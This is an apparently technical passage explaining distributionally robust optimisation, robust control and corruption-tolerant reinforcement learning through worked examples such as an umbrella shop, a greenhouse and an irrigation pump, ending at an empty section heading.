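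$$C(x,D)=h\max(x-D,0)+b\max(D-x,0).$$

If the shop knows the distribution of $D$, it should keep adding umbrellas to its order until the probability of selling out falls to $h/(h+b)$. At that point $P(D\le x)=b/(h+b)$, which is called the *critical ratio*. With $h$ = €1 and $b$ = €4, the ratio is 0.8. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the best order is 117 umbrellas.

### Scarf's order

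In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much the shop should order if it knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Kuhn and colleagues credit him with pioneering distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

His answer follows from rewriting the cost as

$$C(x,D)=\frac{h+b}{2}\,|D-x|+\frac{b-h}{2}\,(D-x).$$

The mean alone fixes the expected value of the second term. For the first, the average of $|D-x|$ can never exceed the root of the average of $(D-x)^2$, so

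$$\mathbb{E}|D-x|\le\sqrt{\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2}.$$

Equality holds if demand takes only two values, equally far above and below $x$. The bound is therefore the exact worst case, as long as the lower value is not negative. Minimising the resulting worst-case cost over $x$ gives

$$x=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac bh}-\sqrt{\frac hb}\right),$$

with a worst-case cost of $\sigma\sqrt{hb}$. For the umbrellas, the order is 115 and the worst-case cost is €40. The worst demand is 140 with probability 0.2 and 90 with probability 0.8. Against that distribution, every order from 90 to 140 has the same expected cost of €40, so the shop would gain nothing by learning that it faced it. This is a saddle point, as in Huber's problem.

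The table compares Scarf's order with the one for normal demand, first when a missed sale costs €4 and then when it costs €19.

| Critical ratio | Order | Expected cost if demand is normal | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 117 (normal) | €28.0 | €40.1 |
| 0.80 | 115 (Scarf) | €28.1 | €40.0 |
| 0.95 | 133 (normal) | €41.3 | €88.9 |
| 0.95 | 141 (Scarf) | €44.1 | €87.2 |

Caution can mean ordering less stock. For critical ratios between 0.5 and about 0.88, Scarf's order is smaller than the order calculated for normally distributed demand, because the worst case includes a high probability of rather low demand.

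The answer also depends heavily on how the shop describes the spread. Suppose it knows that demand lies between 0 and 200, with a mean of 100 and a mean absolute deviation of 16, about the same as for a normal distribution with standard deviation 20. Kuhn and colleagues present a result by Ben-Tal and Hochman which implies that the worst distribution is then the same for every order. Under that distribution, demand is 0 with probability 8%, 100 with probability 84% and 200 with probability 8%. The best order is 100 at a critical ratio of 0.8, but 200 at a ratio of 0.95. This description of the spread allows a standard deviation of 40, twice what Scarf's shop allows.

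### The worst expected loss over a neighbourhood

DRO replaces Scarf's set by any neighbourhood $\mathcal U$ of distributions and solves

$$\min_x\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[C(x,D)],$$

which is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler with costs in place of utilities. Sets fixed by moments contain implausible distributions that a long sales history could rule out. In the 2010s, researchers therefore turned to balls around a reference distribution $P$, usually the past records, which a shop can shrink as the records accumulate.

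Let $L$ be the loss from a fixed order. Suppose that under $P$ the loss is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.09 and 100 with probability 0.01, so the mean is 1.9. Suppose also that no loss above 100 is possible. We want to find the highest mean loss in each neighbourhood when $\varepsilon=0.05$.

Under Huber contamination the opponent scales everything down by 0.95 and puts the remaining 5% on the largest loss:

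$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[L]+\varepsilon\sup L=1.805+5=6.8 .$$

A different opponent can only delete a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability and rescale the rest. Deleting zeros does the most harm and raises the mean to $1.9/0.95=2.0$. This new mean is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst part of a distribution, in this case the worst 95%. In finance, "CVaR at 95%" usually means the average over the worst 5%, which would be 28 here.

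In a total variation ball the opponent can do both, so 5% of the probability moves from a loss of 0 to a loss of 100:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}+\varepsilon\sup L=1.9+5=6.9 .$$

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) derives the total variation formula from the other two in this way. Almost all the damage in the example comes from adding large losses, and deleting small ones contributes 0.1.

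In a KL ball of radius $r$ the opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $w$, subject to $\mathbb{E}_P[w]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}_P[w\log w]\le r$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best weights are proportional to $e^{L/\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, and the worst expected loss is

$$\min_{\alpha>0}\ \Big\{\alpha r+\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{L/\alpha}\big]\Big\}.$$

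At $r=0.05$ this comes to 6.4, and the probability of the largest loss rises from 1% to 5.4%. But, as with the gardener's notebook, a KL ball around past records only reweights them. If the shop has recorded only losses of 0 and 10, the worst case cannot exceed 10 at any radius, and enlarging the ball has no effect once all the probability is on 10.

In a Wasserstein ball the opponent moves demand itself, and the worst expected cost is

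$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_z\big(C(x,z)-\lambda|z-D|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of movement, set just high enough to keep the opponent within budget. For the umbrellas, raising demand by one unit adds at most $b$ to the cost. If demand has no upper limit and $b\ge h$, the worst-case expected cost is therefore $\mathbb{E}_P[C(x,D)]+br$ for every order $x$. The extra term $br$ does not depend on $x$, so allowing for a shift in demand raises the worst-case expected cost but does not change how many umbrellas the shop should order.

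### When the worst case is infinite

With Huber's neighbourhood and no upper limit on demand, the opponent can put 5% of the probability on a demand of a million, or a billion. Every order then has an infinite worst-case cost, so the shop cannot use minimax to choose between them. Total variation has the same problem. A Wasserstein ball avoids it for the umbrellas, because their cost grows only in proportion to demand, but not for squared errors. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that the ball fails for all losses that grow faster than linearly. With squared errors, moving a share $r/s$ of the probability by a distance $s$ uses the ball's full radius $r$, but adds about $rs$ to the mean square, which has no limit as $s$ grows.

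To remedy this, Chen and colleagues confine the contamination to a range that the data support. They use part of the records to choose the range's shape, such as an interval or an ellipsoid around the centre. They use the rest to choose its size, so that with confidence $1-\delta$ it contains at least $1-\gamma$ of the probability. The shop then minimises $1-\varepsilon$ times the average cost inside the range plus $\varepsilon$ times the highest cost inside it.

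Suppose the range for the umbrellas is 60 to 140 and the critical ratio is again 0.8. Without contamination the order is 116. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ it is 119, and from about $\varepsilon=0.11$ upwards it stays at 124, because at that order the largest possible surplus and the largest possible shortage both cost €64.

The guarantee has a separate term for demand outside the range. In one version, this term is the root mean square cost times the square root of the probability that demand falls outside the range, so a 5% probability makes it 22% of the root mean square cost. It relies on extreme costs not being too large, which the shop cannot check against past records if it fears a new kind of demand. The method also needs at least 738 records, about two years of daily sales, just to choose the size when $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05.

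Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated orders for five products, with a cost of 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit short. Demand had heavy tails, and in some tests 10% or 20% of it came from sudden surges absent from the training data. With surges, their method gave the best combination of average cost and variability. Without surges, it was too cautious at large $\varepsilon$, but at its best setting it did about as well as the other methods. It took 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 for the KL methods and 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers. One of the KL methods, a Bayesian one, gave practically the same results at radii of 5 and 10, which is the saturation described above. The comparisons show each method over a range of settings, but a shop has to choose a single setting in advance.

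A test on Californian house prices included that step. The researchers trained linear models on the eastern half of the data, chose the settings by holding out areas within it, and predicted prices in the westernmost fifth. The average error was about 107,000 dollars for their method, 123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and 127,000 for ordinary training. In a third test, which classified online comments, they added their contamination term to group DRO, a method that minimises the highest loss among the groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 46% to 52%.

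### How large should the neighbourhood be?

If the shop expects demand to follow the same distribution as before, the only gap left to cover is sampling error, and that can be calculated. For a small KL radius, Blanchet and colleagues give the approximation

$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[L]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(L)} .$$

With $n$ records and $r=1.645^2/(2n)$, the right-hand side is the usual upper 95% confidence limit for the average loss. This radius is proportional to $1/n$ and equals 0.0135 for 100 records. The approximation is poor for larger balls. In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 100, it gives 5.1 at $r=0.05$, but the exact figure is 6.4.

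A more obvious approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. A KL ball around a finite sample cannot contain a continuous distribution, however large its radius. A Wasserstein ball can, but with $d$ products and $n$ records, the necessary radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is large. With ten products, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many records. Blanchet and colleagues recommend a less demanding rule, which is to choose the smallest radius at which the ball has, say, a 95% chance of containing some distribution whose best decision is also best for the true distribution.

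None of this determines what radius to use for a shift. Records from ordinary autumns contain no information about how far an extraordinary one could depart from them, and Chen and colleagues accept that past data cannot identify their $\varepsilon$ either. Blanchet and colleagues say the choice depends partly on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. To prepare for changes of a size it has already seen, the shop can hold out its most unusual past seasons and check which radius would have worked best, as in the house-price test.

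### Familiar methods that turn out to be DRO

For KL balls, the approximation is the average loss plus a penalty for variability in the losses. Statisticians call adding such a penalty *regularisation*, and they used it to reduce overfitting long before anyone linked it to worst cases.

Suppose the shop predicts demand from the week's rainfall $a$, using a forecast of the form $\theta a$, and judges it by the absolute error. If an opponent may change the rainfall figures by $r$ on average but not the demand, each unit of change moves the forecast by $|\theta|$. The worst average error is therefore the ordinary average error plus $r|\theta|$. Minimising it means fitting the data while keeping the coefficient small. With many predictors, $|\theta|$ becomes a norm of the list of coefficients, and the way the opponent's movements are measured determines which norm. For squared errors, and with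 a squared distance as the cost of movement, the same reasoning leads exactly to the *square-root lasso*, a standard method for regressions with many predictors:

$$\min_\theta\Big(\sqrt{\text{average squared error}}+\sqrt{r}\,\|\theta\|\Big)^2 .$$

Under this equivalence, the strength of the penalty is the radius, so a forecaster can choose it by asking how wrong the rainfall figures might be. The equivalence also weakens the case for DRO as a new technique, because in these cases a shop that already uses the penalty would get the same forecasts from DRO.

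### Opposite treatment of the same record

DRO assumes that the past records are sound. Blanchet and colleagues, who recommend caution about a later shift but optimism about repairing earlier contamination, express each attitude as a formula. The cautious choice is

$$\min_x\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[C(x,D)].$$

The optimistic choice replaces the maximum with a second minimum:

$$\min_x\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[C(x,D)],$$

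where $\mathcal R$ contains the distributions that might have existed before the corruption.

A pessimist and an optimist can use the same set of distributions and reach very different answers. Take the losses of 0, 10 and 100 again, and suppose that 5% of the records are false. The clean distribution is one of those that can remain after deleting 5% of the records. A pessimist assumes the false records are among the zeros and estimates the true mean as 2.0, while an optimist assumes they are the largest losses and estimates it as 0.53.

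Pessimism can make the shop order far too much if the records contain errors. Suppose it has 100 records, of which 99 look like the normal demand above and the last is 1,000, a typing error. Let a missed sale cost €19, which makes the critical ratio 0.95. Calculating directly from the records gives an order of about 135, since a single wild value hardly affects a percentile. A KL ball of radius 0.0135 raises the order to about 141, and one of radius 0.05 raises it to about 940. At the larger radius, the opponent can raise the probability of the false record from 1% to 5.5%. Once that probability exceeds 5%, stocking up for a demand of 1,000 is worthwhile despite the risk of unsold umbrellas.

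Optimism works well on this record. Blanchet, Li and colleagues repair the data and fit the model in one step in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024). Their set $\mathcal R$ is like a Wasserstein ball, except that moving a record by a distance $s$ uses, for example, $\sqrt s$ of the budget. Bringing the 1,000 back to 100 then uses 30 and reduces the absolute error by 900. Bringing a record of 125 back to 100 uses 5 and reduces the error by only 25. The method therefore moves the most distant records and leaves the others in place. If a move used $s^2$ instead, every record would move a little. They choose the budget by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. When they fitted the volatilities implied by option prices, their surfaces were 30.4% smoother than those of the baseline methods, and the average percentage error was 6.3%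 lower.

But if the 1,000 came from a real week of storms, the repair removes the event the shop should prepare for. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the shop has to find out what happened that week.

### Bad records and changing demand together

A shop may have typing errors in its records and also face different demand next autumn. Some earlier methods handle both problems with one enlarged neighbourhood around the contaminated sample. Li and colleagues object that this treats bad training records as if they were unusual future demand. They propose that any combined method should reduce to ordinary robust estimation when there is no shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation when there are no bad records. Many existing methods fail at least one of these checks.

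Their own method treats the two problems separately. The Wasserstein ball surrounds the clean distribution, which the shop never observes, and an opponent has replaced a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample. For losses such as the absolute error of a linear forecast, they first turn the worst case into an average loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the data, as in the rainfall example. At each step, the fitting algorithm then estimates the averages it needs over the clean records, using a robust mean of the kind developed for hundreds of dimensions.

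The resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times the product of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the spread of the predictors, the size of the best coefficients and the steepness of the loss. The sample size must grow roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of predictors. More records do not remove the error, and cutting the share of bad records from 4% to 1% only halves the bound. The result also requires a convex loss with limited steepness, which excludes squared errors and neural networks.

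### Is DRO too cautious?

Scarf's rule is a good example for critics of worst-case ordering. It guards against demand that takes only two values, which no shop will ever see. At a critical ratio of 0.95, the rule costs 7% more than an order that assumes normal demand if that assumption is right, and it lowers the guaranteed maximum cost by 2%.

More generally, if demand does not shift and the radius shrinks like $1/n$, Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that the DRO estimate has the same large-sample variance as the ordinary one and a bias about as large as the standard error. Its mean squared error is therefore higher. They also cite work in which optimistic decisions sometimes did better on new data than ordinary ones, with no comparable assurance for DRO.

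Defenders of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) reply that mean squared error in a large, stable sample is the wrong test of the method. DRO is meant for samples that are small relative to the number of quantities to estimate, and for people who care about particular bad outcomes, such as large errors for a minority of customers. For some loss functions with sharp corners, it can even converge faster than ordinary estimation. This is a fair defence of DRO where there is reason to fear a shift or a shortage of data, but it gives a shop with long, stable records no reason to use it.

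Much of the excess caution comes from letting the opponent change everything equally easily. A decision-maker who knows more can restrict the changes. Blanchet and colleagues describe an investment problem in which changing a past return uses less of the opponent's budget if option prices at the time implied high volatility. The opponent then mainly changes returns that investors considered uncertain. The shop could likewise make changes to the demand for a new design use little of the budget, and changes to the demand for plain black umbrellas use much more, because that demand has hardly varied in ten years.

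## Controlling a system whose model is slightly wrong

A controller acts repeatedly on the same system, and each action changes the state it acts on next, so a small modelling error can compound. In the 1970s, the leading method for designing controllers was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which finds the controller with the lowest average loss when the dynamics are linear, the loss is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. Engineers knew that controllers of this type tolerate large modelling errors if they can observe the whole state of the system. Most real controllers can't, and early trials went badly. In one simulated design study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

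*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that an LQG controller is not guaranteed to tolerate any modelling error, however small.

### An optimal controller with no room for error

Doyle's example has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which should both stay at zero but run away from it if nobody intervenes:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

The controller chooses $u$ and observes only $y$. The disturbances $w$ and $v$ are white noise (their values at different moments are independent) with intensities $\sigma$ and 1. The goal is to minimise the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$.

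The optimal controller estimates both states with a Kalman filter, which simulates the model and corrects each estimate by $d$ times the gap between the measurement $y$ and the estimate of $x_1$. The controller then sets $u$ to $-f$ times the sum of the two estimates. The best gains are $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$.

Now suppose the actuator delivers $mu$ instead of $u$, while the filter still assumes $m=1$. Deviations from zero then behave like $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

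$$(s-1)^2\big(s^2+(d+f-2)s+1+df\big)+m\,df\,(2s-1)=0 .$$

They die out only if every solution has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients of this polynomial to be positive. The constant term is $1+df-m\,df$, so the system is unstable once

$$m>1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 5.6% stronger or 7.9% weaker than the model assumes. If it is 10% too strong, the deviation doubles about every 7.6 units of time. With $q=\sigma=9{,}600$, an actuator 0.01% too strong is enough to cause instability, and larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make the margin arbitrarily small.

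The cause is in the constant term, which is $1+df$, from the controller's internal model, minus $m\,df$, from the real actuator. When $df$ is large, stability depends on two large numbers nearly cancelling. A controller that could observe both states would not need the internal model. Its equation would be $s^2+(mf-2)s+1=0$, so the system would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$. With $q=1$, that allows any actuator with more than about 47% of its assumed strength.

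LQG allows only for noise that is independent of the controller's actions. An actuator error amounts to an extra disturbance $(m-1)u$, which grows as the controller acts more strongly. Doyle pointed out that engineers often assumed more noise, or lowered the penalty on control effort, believing this made a design less sensitive. In his example, both changes shrink the margin.

He suggested adding carefully chosen fictitious noise to the filter's model instead. If the assumed noise enters only through the actuator, the controller tolerates an actuator 8% stronger than modelled when the noise intensity is 1, and about 500% stronger when it is one million. But the filter then gives noisy measurements too much weight, so the controller performs worse than the LQG optimum if the original model was right.

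### Bounding the worst amplification

H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed in 1981, makes no assumption about the probabilities of disturbances. Let $z$ contain the quantities the designer wants to keep small. The controller must satisfy

$$\int |z|^2\,dt\ \le\ g^2\int|w|^2\,dt$$

for every disturbance $w$ of finite total energy, with the amplification limit $g$ as small as possible. For a linear system, the smallest such $g$ is the largest amplification at any frequency.

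This limit also bounds the effect of modelling errors. In Doyle's example, let the disturbance enter at the actuator and let the control $u$ be the quantity to keep small. With $q=\sigma=1$, the LQG controller amplifies a steady disturbance 17.9 times, and disturbances at other frequencies less. An actuator error feeds a share $|m-1|$ of the control back as a disturbance, and the effect shrinks on each trip round the loop if $17.9\,|m-1|<1$. This is the *small-gain theorem*, and it again gives a margin of 5.6%. It also covers errors that vary over time or depend on frequency, as long as they stay below that size.

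A controller designed for this criterion can reduce the amplification towards 1, but not below it, and so tolerate actuator errors of almost 100%. Near that limit, it reacts very strongly to measurement noise and performs much worse on average. In 1989, Doyle and three colleagues made the method practical by showing how to compute H-infinity controllers from two matrix equations similar to those of LQG. The controllers are still designed for the most harmful disturbance of a given energy, even if that disturbance is very unlikely.

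### A KL bound on the noise

Another approach keeps the normal distribution as a reference and lets an opponent change it, subject to a penalty. Suppose a greenhouse is 4 degrees too warm. The gardener can cool it by $u$ degrees, which adds $u^2$ to the loss, and then the temperature changes randomly by $w$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total loss is $u^2+(c+w)^2$, where $c=4-u$ is the excess heat left after cooling. If the noise model is right, the best choice is $u=2$, with an expected loss of 9.

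Let $P$ be the reference distribution of $w$. If the opponent may replace it with any $Q$ but pays $\theta$ per unit of KL divergence, the gardener faces

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[(c+w)^2]-\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\Big\}
=\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{(c+w)^2/\theta}\big]
=\frac{c^2}{1-2/\theta}-\frac\theta2\log\Big(1-\frac2\theta\Big).$$

The middle expression is the *risk-sensitive* cost, which control theorists had studied since the 1970s as a way to penalise variable outcomes. At $\theta=4$ the remaining heat counts double, so the gardener cools by 2.67 degrees. The opponent's best reply is noise with mean 1.33 and variance 2, which has a KL divergence of 1.04 from the reference noise. Cooling by 2.67 degrees is therefore the minimax choice for a KL ball of that radius. It lowers the worst expected cost from 17.2 to 16.2, but raises the expected cost under the reference noise from 9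 to 9.9.

At $\theta=2$ or below, the opponent can make the cost infinite. The same limit appears in H-infinity control, where the opponent picks $w$ directly and incurs a penalty of $g^2w^2$. This also multiplies $c^2$ by $1/(1-1/g^2)$, so setting $g^2=\theta/2$ gives the same cooling. For linear systems with quadratic costs and normal reference noise, the H-infinity game and the risk-sensitive problem give the same controller.

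Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax Optimal Control of Stochastic Uncertain Systems with Relative Entropy Constraints*, extended this from one decision to continuous control with incomplete measurements. They find the minimax controller by solving risk-sensitive problems and searching over the single number $\theta$. A fixed KL bound would not cover a permanent modelling error, because the divergence from such an error keeps accumulating. They therefore let the bound grow with signals such as the control $u$. For example, if noise of intensity 1 enters at the actuator, and the actuator applies $mu$ instead of $u$, the error adds $\tfrac12(m-1)^2\int u^2dt$ to the divergence, which a bound proportional to $\int u^2dt$ can cover.

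Doyle's noise model doesn't meet that condition. His $w$ pushes both states equally, while the actuator error pushes only $x_2$. Such a push has probability zero under the reference model, so the KL divergence of the perturbed system from the reference model is infinite, however small the error. A designer who wants KL protection has to add noise at the actuator first, as with Doyle's fictitious noise.

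### Wasserstein versions

A Wasserstein ball avoids the infinite divergence. In the greenhouse, suppose an opponent can move each disturbance, but $\lambda$ times the squared distance is subtracted from its objective. This multiplies the penalty on the remaining heat by $1/(1-1/\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda=2$ gives the same 2.67 degrees of cooling, even if the reference has no noise.

Taskesen and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, put a separate Wasserstein ball around the normal distribution of the noise at each time step. They proved that a controller linear in the measurements is still optimal, even though the opponent may choose noise that is not normal. An algorithm finds the least favourable noise, and the controller uses an ordinary Kalman filter designed for that noise. But the model assumes that the noises are independent of one another, so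 the guarantee doesn't cover an actuator error, which depends on the control.

In *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control*, Kargin and colleagues (2024) allow disturbances to be correlated over time and compare the controller with one that is given all future disturbances in advance. Their optimal controller would need unlimited memory, so they compute a finite approximation that keeps the system stable.

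### Economists who doubt their models

Central banks and households also act repeatedly on models they don't fully trust. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control to such problems, most fully in their book *Robustness* (2008). Kuhn and colleagues describe the aim as finding policies that perform well across a range of possible model errors. The decision-maker has a reference model and imagines an opponent who distorts it, with a penalty of $\theta$ per unit of KL divergence, as in the greenhouse.

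The penalty parameter $\theta$ has no obvious value, so Hansen and Sargent choose it by considering which model errors the available data could have revealed. For each $\theta$, they compute the worst-case model, simulate data sets as long as the real one from both it and the original model, and use a likelihood ratio test to guess which model produced each set. The *detection error probability* is the average of the test's error rates under the two models. If it is close to one half, the models are hard to tell apart with that much data. If it is close to zero, the decision-maker is guarding against a model the data have ruled out. A typical choice is a $\theta$ that gives a detection error probability of 10% or 20%.

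Suppose quarterly consumption growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the worst-case model differs only in having a mean lower by $\delta$. With $n$ quarters of data, the detection error probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,\delta}{2\times0.5}\right).$$

For 50 years of data and a probability of 10%, $\delta$ is 0.09 points a quarter, or 0.36 points a year. A household that estimates annual growth at 2% would then plan for about 1.64%. With a probability of 20%, it would plan for 1.76%.

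This is a better way to choose a radius than picking a number arbitrarily, but it measures only errors that past data could have failed to reveal, not the size of a later shift such as a financial crisis.

Christopher Sims (2001) objected, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, that the worst-case model may contain beliefs the decision-maker would reject on inspection. That model also depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose, so a lender and a borrower with the same data and reference model will plan for opposite errors in the interest rate. One response is to examine the worst-case model before acting on it, for example with the detection calculation.

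Evidence for the theory is also hard to find in behaviour. In the economy studied in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999), a household that fears its model is wrong consumes and saves exactly like a more patient household that trusts its model, so only asset prices could distinguish the two.

### Worst cases in every state

Many decision problems have no linear equations, only states, actions and probabilities of moving between them. In a *Markov decision process*, taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to the next state $s'$ with probability $p(s')$. A reward received one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma$ below 1. Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both published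 in 2005, replaced each transition distribution with a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$. The worst-case value $V$ of each state then solves

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

We can start from any values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, because neither the maximum nor the minimum can enlarge the largest difference between two sets of values. With KL sets, the inner minimum can be found by searching over one number, so the calculation takes only slightly longer than the ordinary one.

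The equation assumes that nature chooses separately for every state and action. A nursery's irrigation pump shows what this assumption does. The pump is either working or broken. Each week it earns 10 if run hard, 7 if run gently and nothing while broken, and $\gamma=0.9$. Hot weather causes more breakdowns, but the repair firm comes quickly because nobody needs a boiler mended. In cold weather the reverse is true. The owner doesn't know which kind of weather to expect. If a working pump breaks down with probability $p$ and a broken one gets repaired with probability $q$, the values of the two states satisfy

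$$V_W=r+0.9\big[(1-p)V_W+pV_B\big],\qquad V_B=0.9\big[qV_W+(1-q)V_B\big].$$

| Conditions | Weekly breakdown risk, hard / gentle | Weekly chance of repair | Value if run hard | Value if run gently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% / 1% | 20% | 86 | 68 |
| Hot | 30% / 4% | 80% | 75 | 67 |
| Hot while working, cold while broken | 30% / 4% | 20% | 51 | 62 |

The robust equation uses the last row, so its solution is to run gently. But running hard is better in cold weather, in hot weather and in any weather in between. The case in the last row could occur only if the weather turned cold every time the pump broke.

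Epstein and Schneider called the separate-choice condition rectangularity. As in Ellsberg's urn, it keeps plans consistent by adding combinations that nobody believes in. Without it, the Bellman equation gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy for general sets is NP-hard. The best policy may also depend on past events, since a quick repair is evidence of hot weather, which the owner could use to decide how to run the pump next week.

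A compromise is to let nature choose once per state, for all actions together. The Bellman approach still works, but the best policy may involve choosing actions at random. The compromise wouldn't help the pump's owner, because the harmful link is between two states, working and broken.

### Learning from corrupted rewards

So far, the decision-maker has had a model but doubted its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards, but broken sensors, fake users and false preference labels can make some of the recorded rewards false.

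*Q-learning* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for the next state. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study the case where each reward is replaced by an arbitrary value with probability $\varepsilon$. They assume only that the true rewards have bounded means and variance at most $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ now stands for a standard deviation.

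Their lower bound, first released in 2025, states that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

however much data it has. The proof needs only one state and one action. In world 1, the true reward is $+\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon/(4(1-\varepsilon))$ and 0 otherwise. In world 2, the rare reward is $-\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead. The corruption in each world adds mostly rewards of the opposite sign, in proportions that make the observed distributions identical.

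With $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.04$, the learner in either world sees +5 on 2% of steps, −5 on 2% and 0 on the rest. The true mean is +0.052 in world 1 and −0.052 in world 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are +0.52 and −0.52, so any estimate is off by at least 0.52 in at least one world.

This is the same kind of ambiguity that limits the median, but here the floor is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$ because rare, large rewards may be real. If the true rewards had no randomness, the median observed reward for each state and action would eventually recover them exactly for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. With a single action the learner also has no decision to get wrong, but if there were a second action that always gave a reward of 0, the learner could not tell which was better.

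Maity and Mitra's algorithm replaces each new reward with a trimmed mean of all rewards seen so far for that state and action, and discards the result if it is implausibly large. One part of its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The other part is permanent and of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$, where $\lambda$ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. If that share is 1%, the permanent part is 100 times the lower bound, up to constants. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

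In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) removed the factor $1/\lambda$ by collecting data in long batches and updating the estimates once per batch. The batched method also tolerates false records of the next state. When only rewards are false, its permanent error depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the lower bound.

Researchers on *bandits*, problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only its reward, usually limit corruption differently. In Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, the limit is the total amount $C$ by which an opponent changes all the rewards. The expected reward is a linear function of $d$ known features. *Regret* is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If the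 noise has finite variance, their algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$d\sqrt T+d\max(1,C),$$

apart from logarithms. It applies the Huber loss to each new reward, with a scale that grows for unfamiliar actions, and the work per round doesn't increase with time.

A single false reward of a million makes this guarantee useless for any realistic $T$, whereas Maity and Mitra's bounds don't depend on the size of a false reward. Changing 4% of the rewards by 1 each makes $C=0.04T$, so the guaranteed loss per round no longer shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The bound is most informative when the total corruption grows more slowly than $T$, for example when an attacker has a fixed budget. Heavier tails also increase the corruption term, and if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the bound becomes $dT^{2/3}+dT^{1/6}\max(1,C)$.

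A control engineer who wants to estimate the dynamics themselves faces a further difficulty. In a system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\text{noise}$, each recorded state serves as the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next, so one false record spoils two equations. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, estimate $A$ from a single run of length $T$ in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is false. If there are $n$ states and $A$ has $k$ non-zero entries, the total error in $A$ and the estimated corruptions is of order

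$$\sqrt{\frac kT}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon},$$

again apart from logarithms. With 10 states and 1% false records, the second term is 0.32 however long the run. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi consider the rate probably near-optimal for estimating both together, but not for $A$ alone.

Their proof requires the times of the false records to be independent of the data, which excludes a sensor that fails when the system is under stress. It also requires a system that settles down by itself, and Doyle's system does not. If an engineer uses such an estimate for control, its error becomes a modelling error, and the controller needs enough margin to tolerate it.

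### When the forecast changes the outcome

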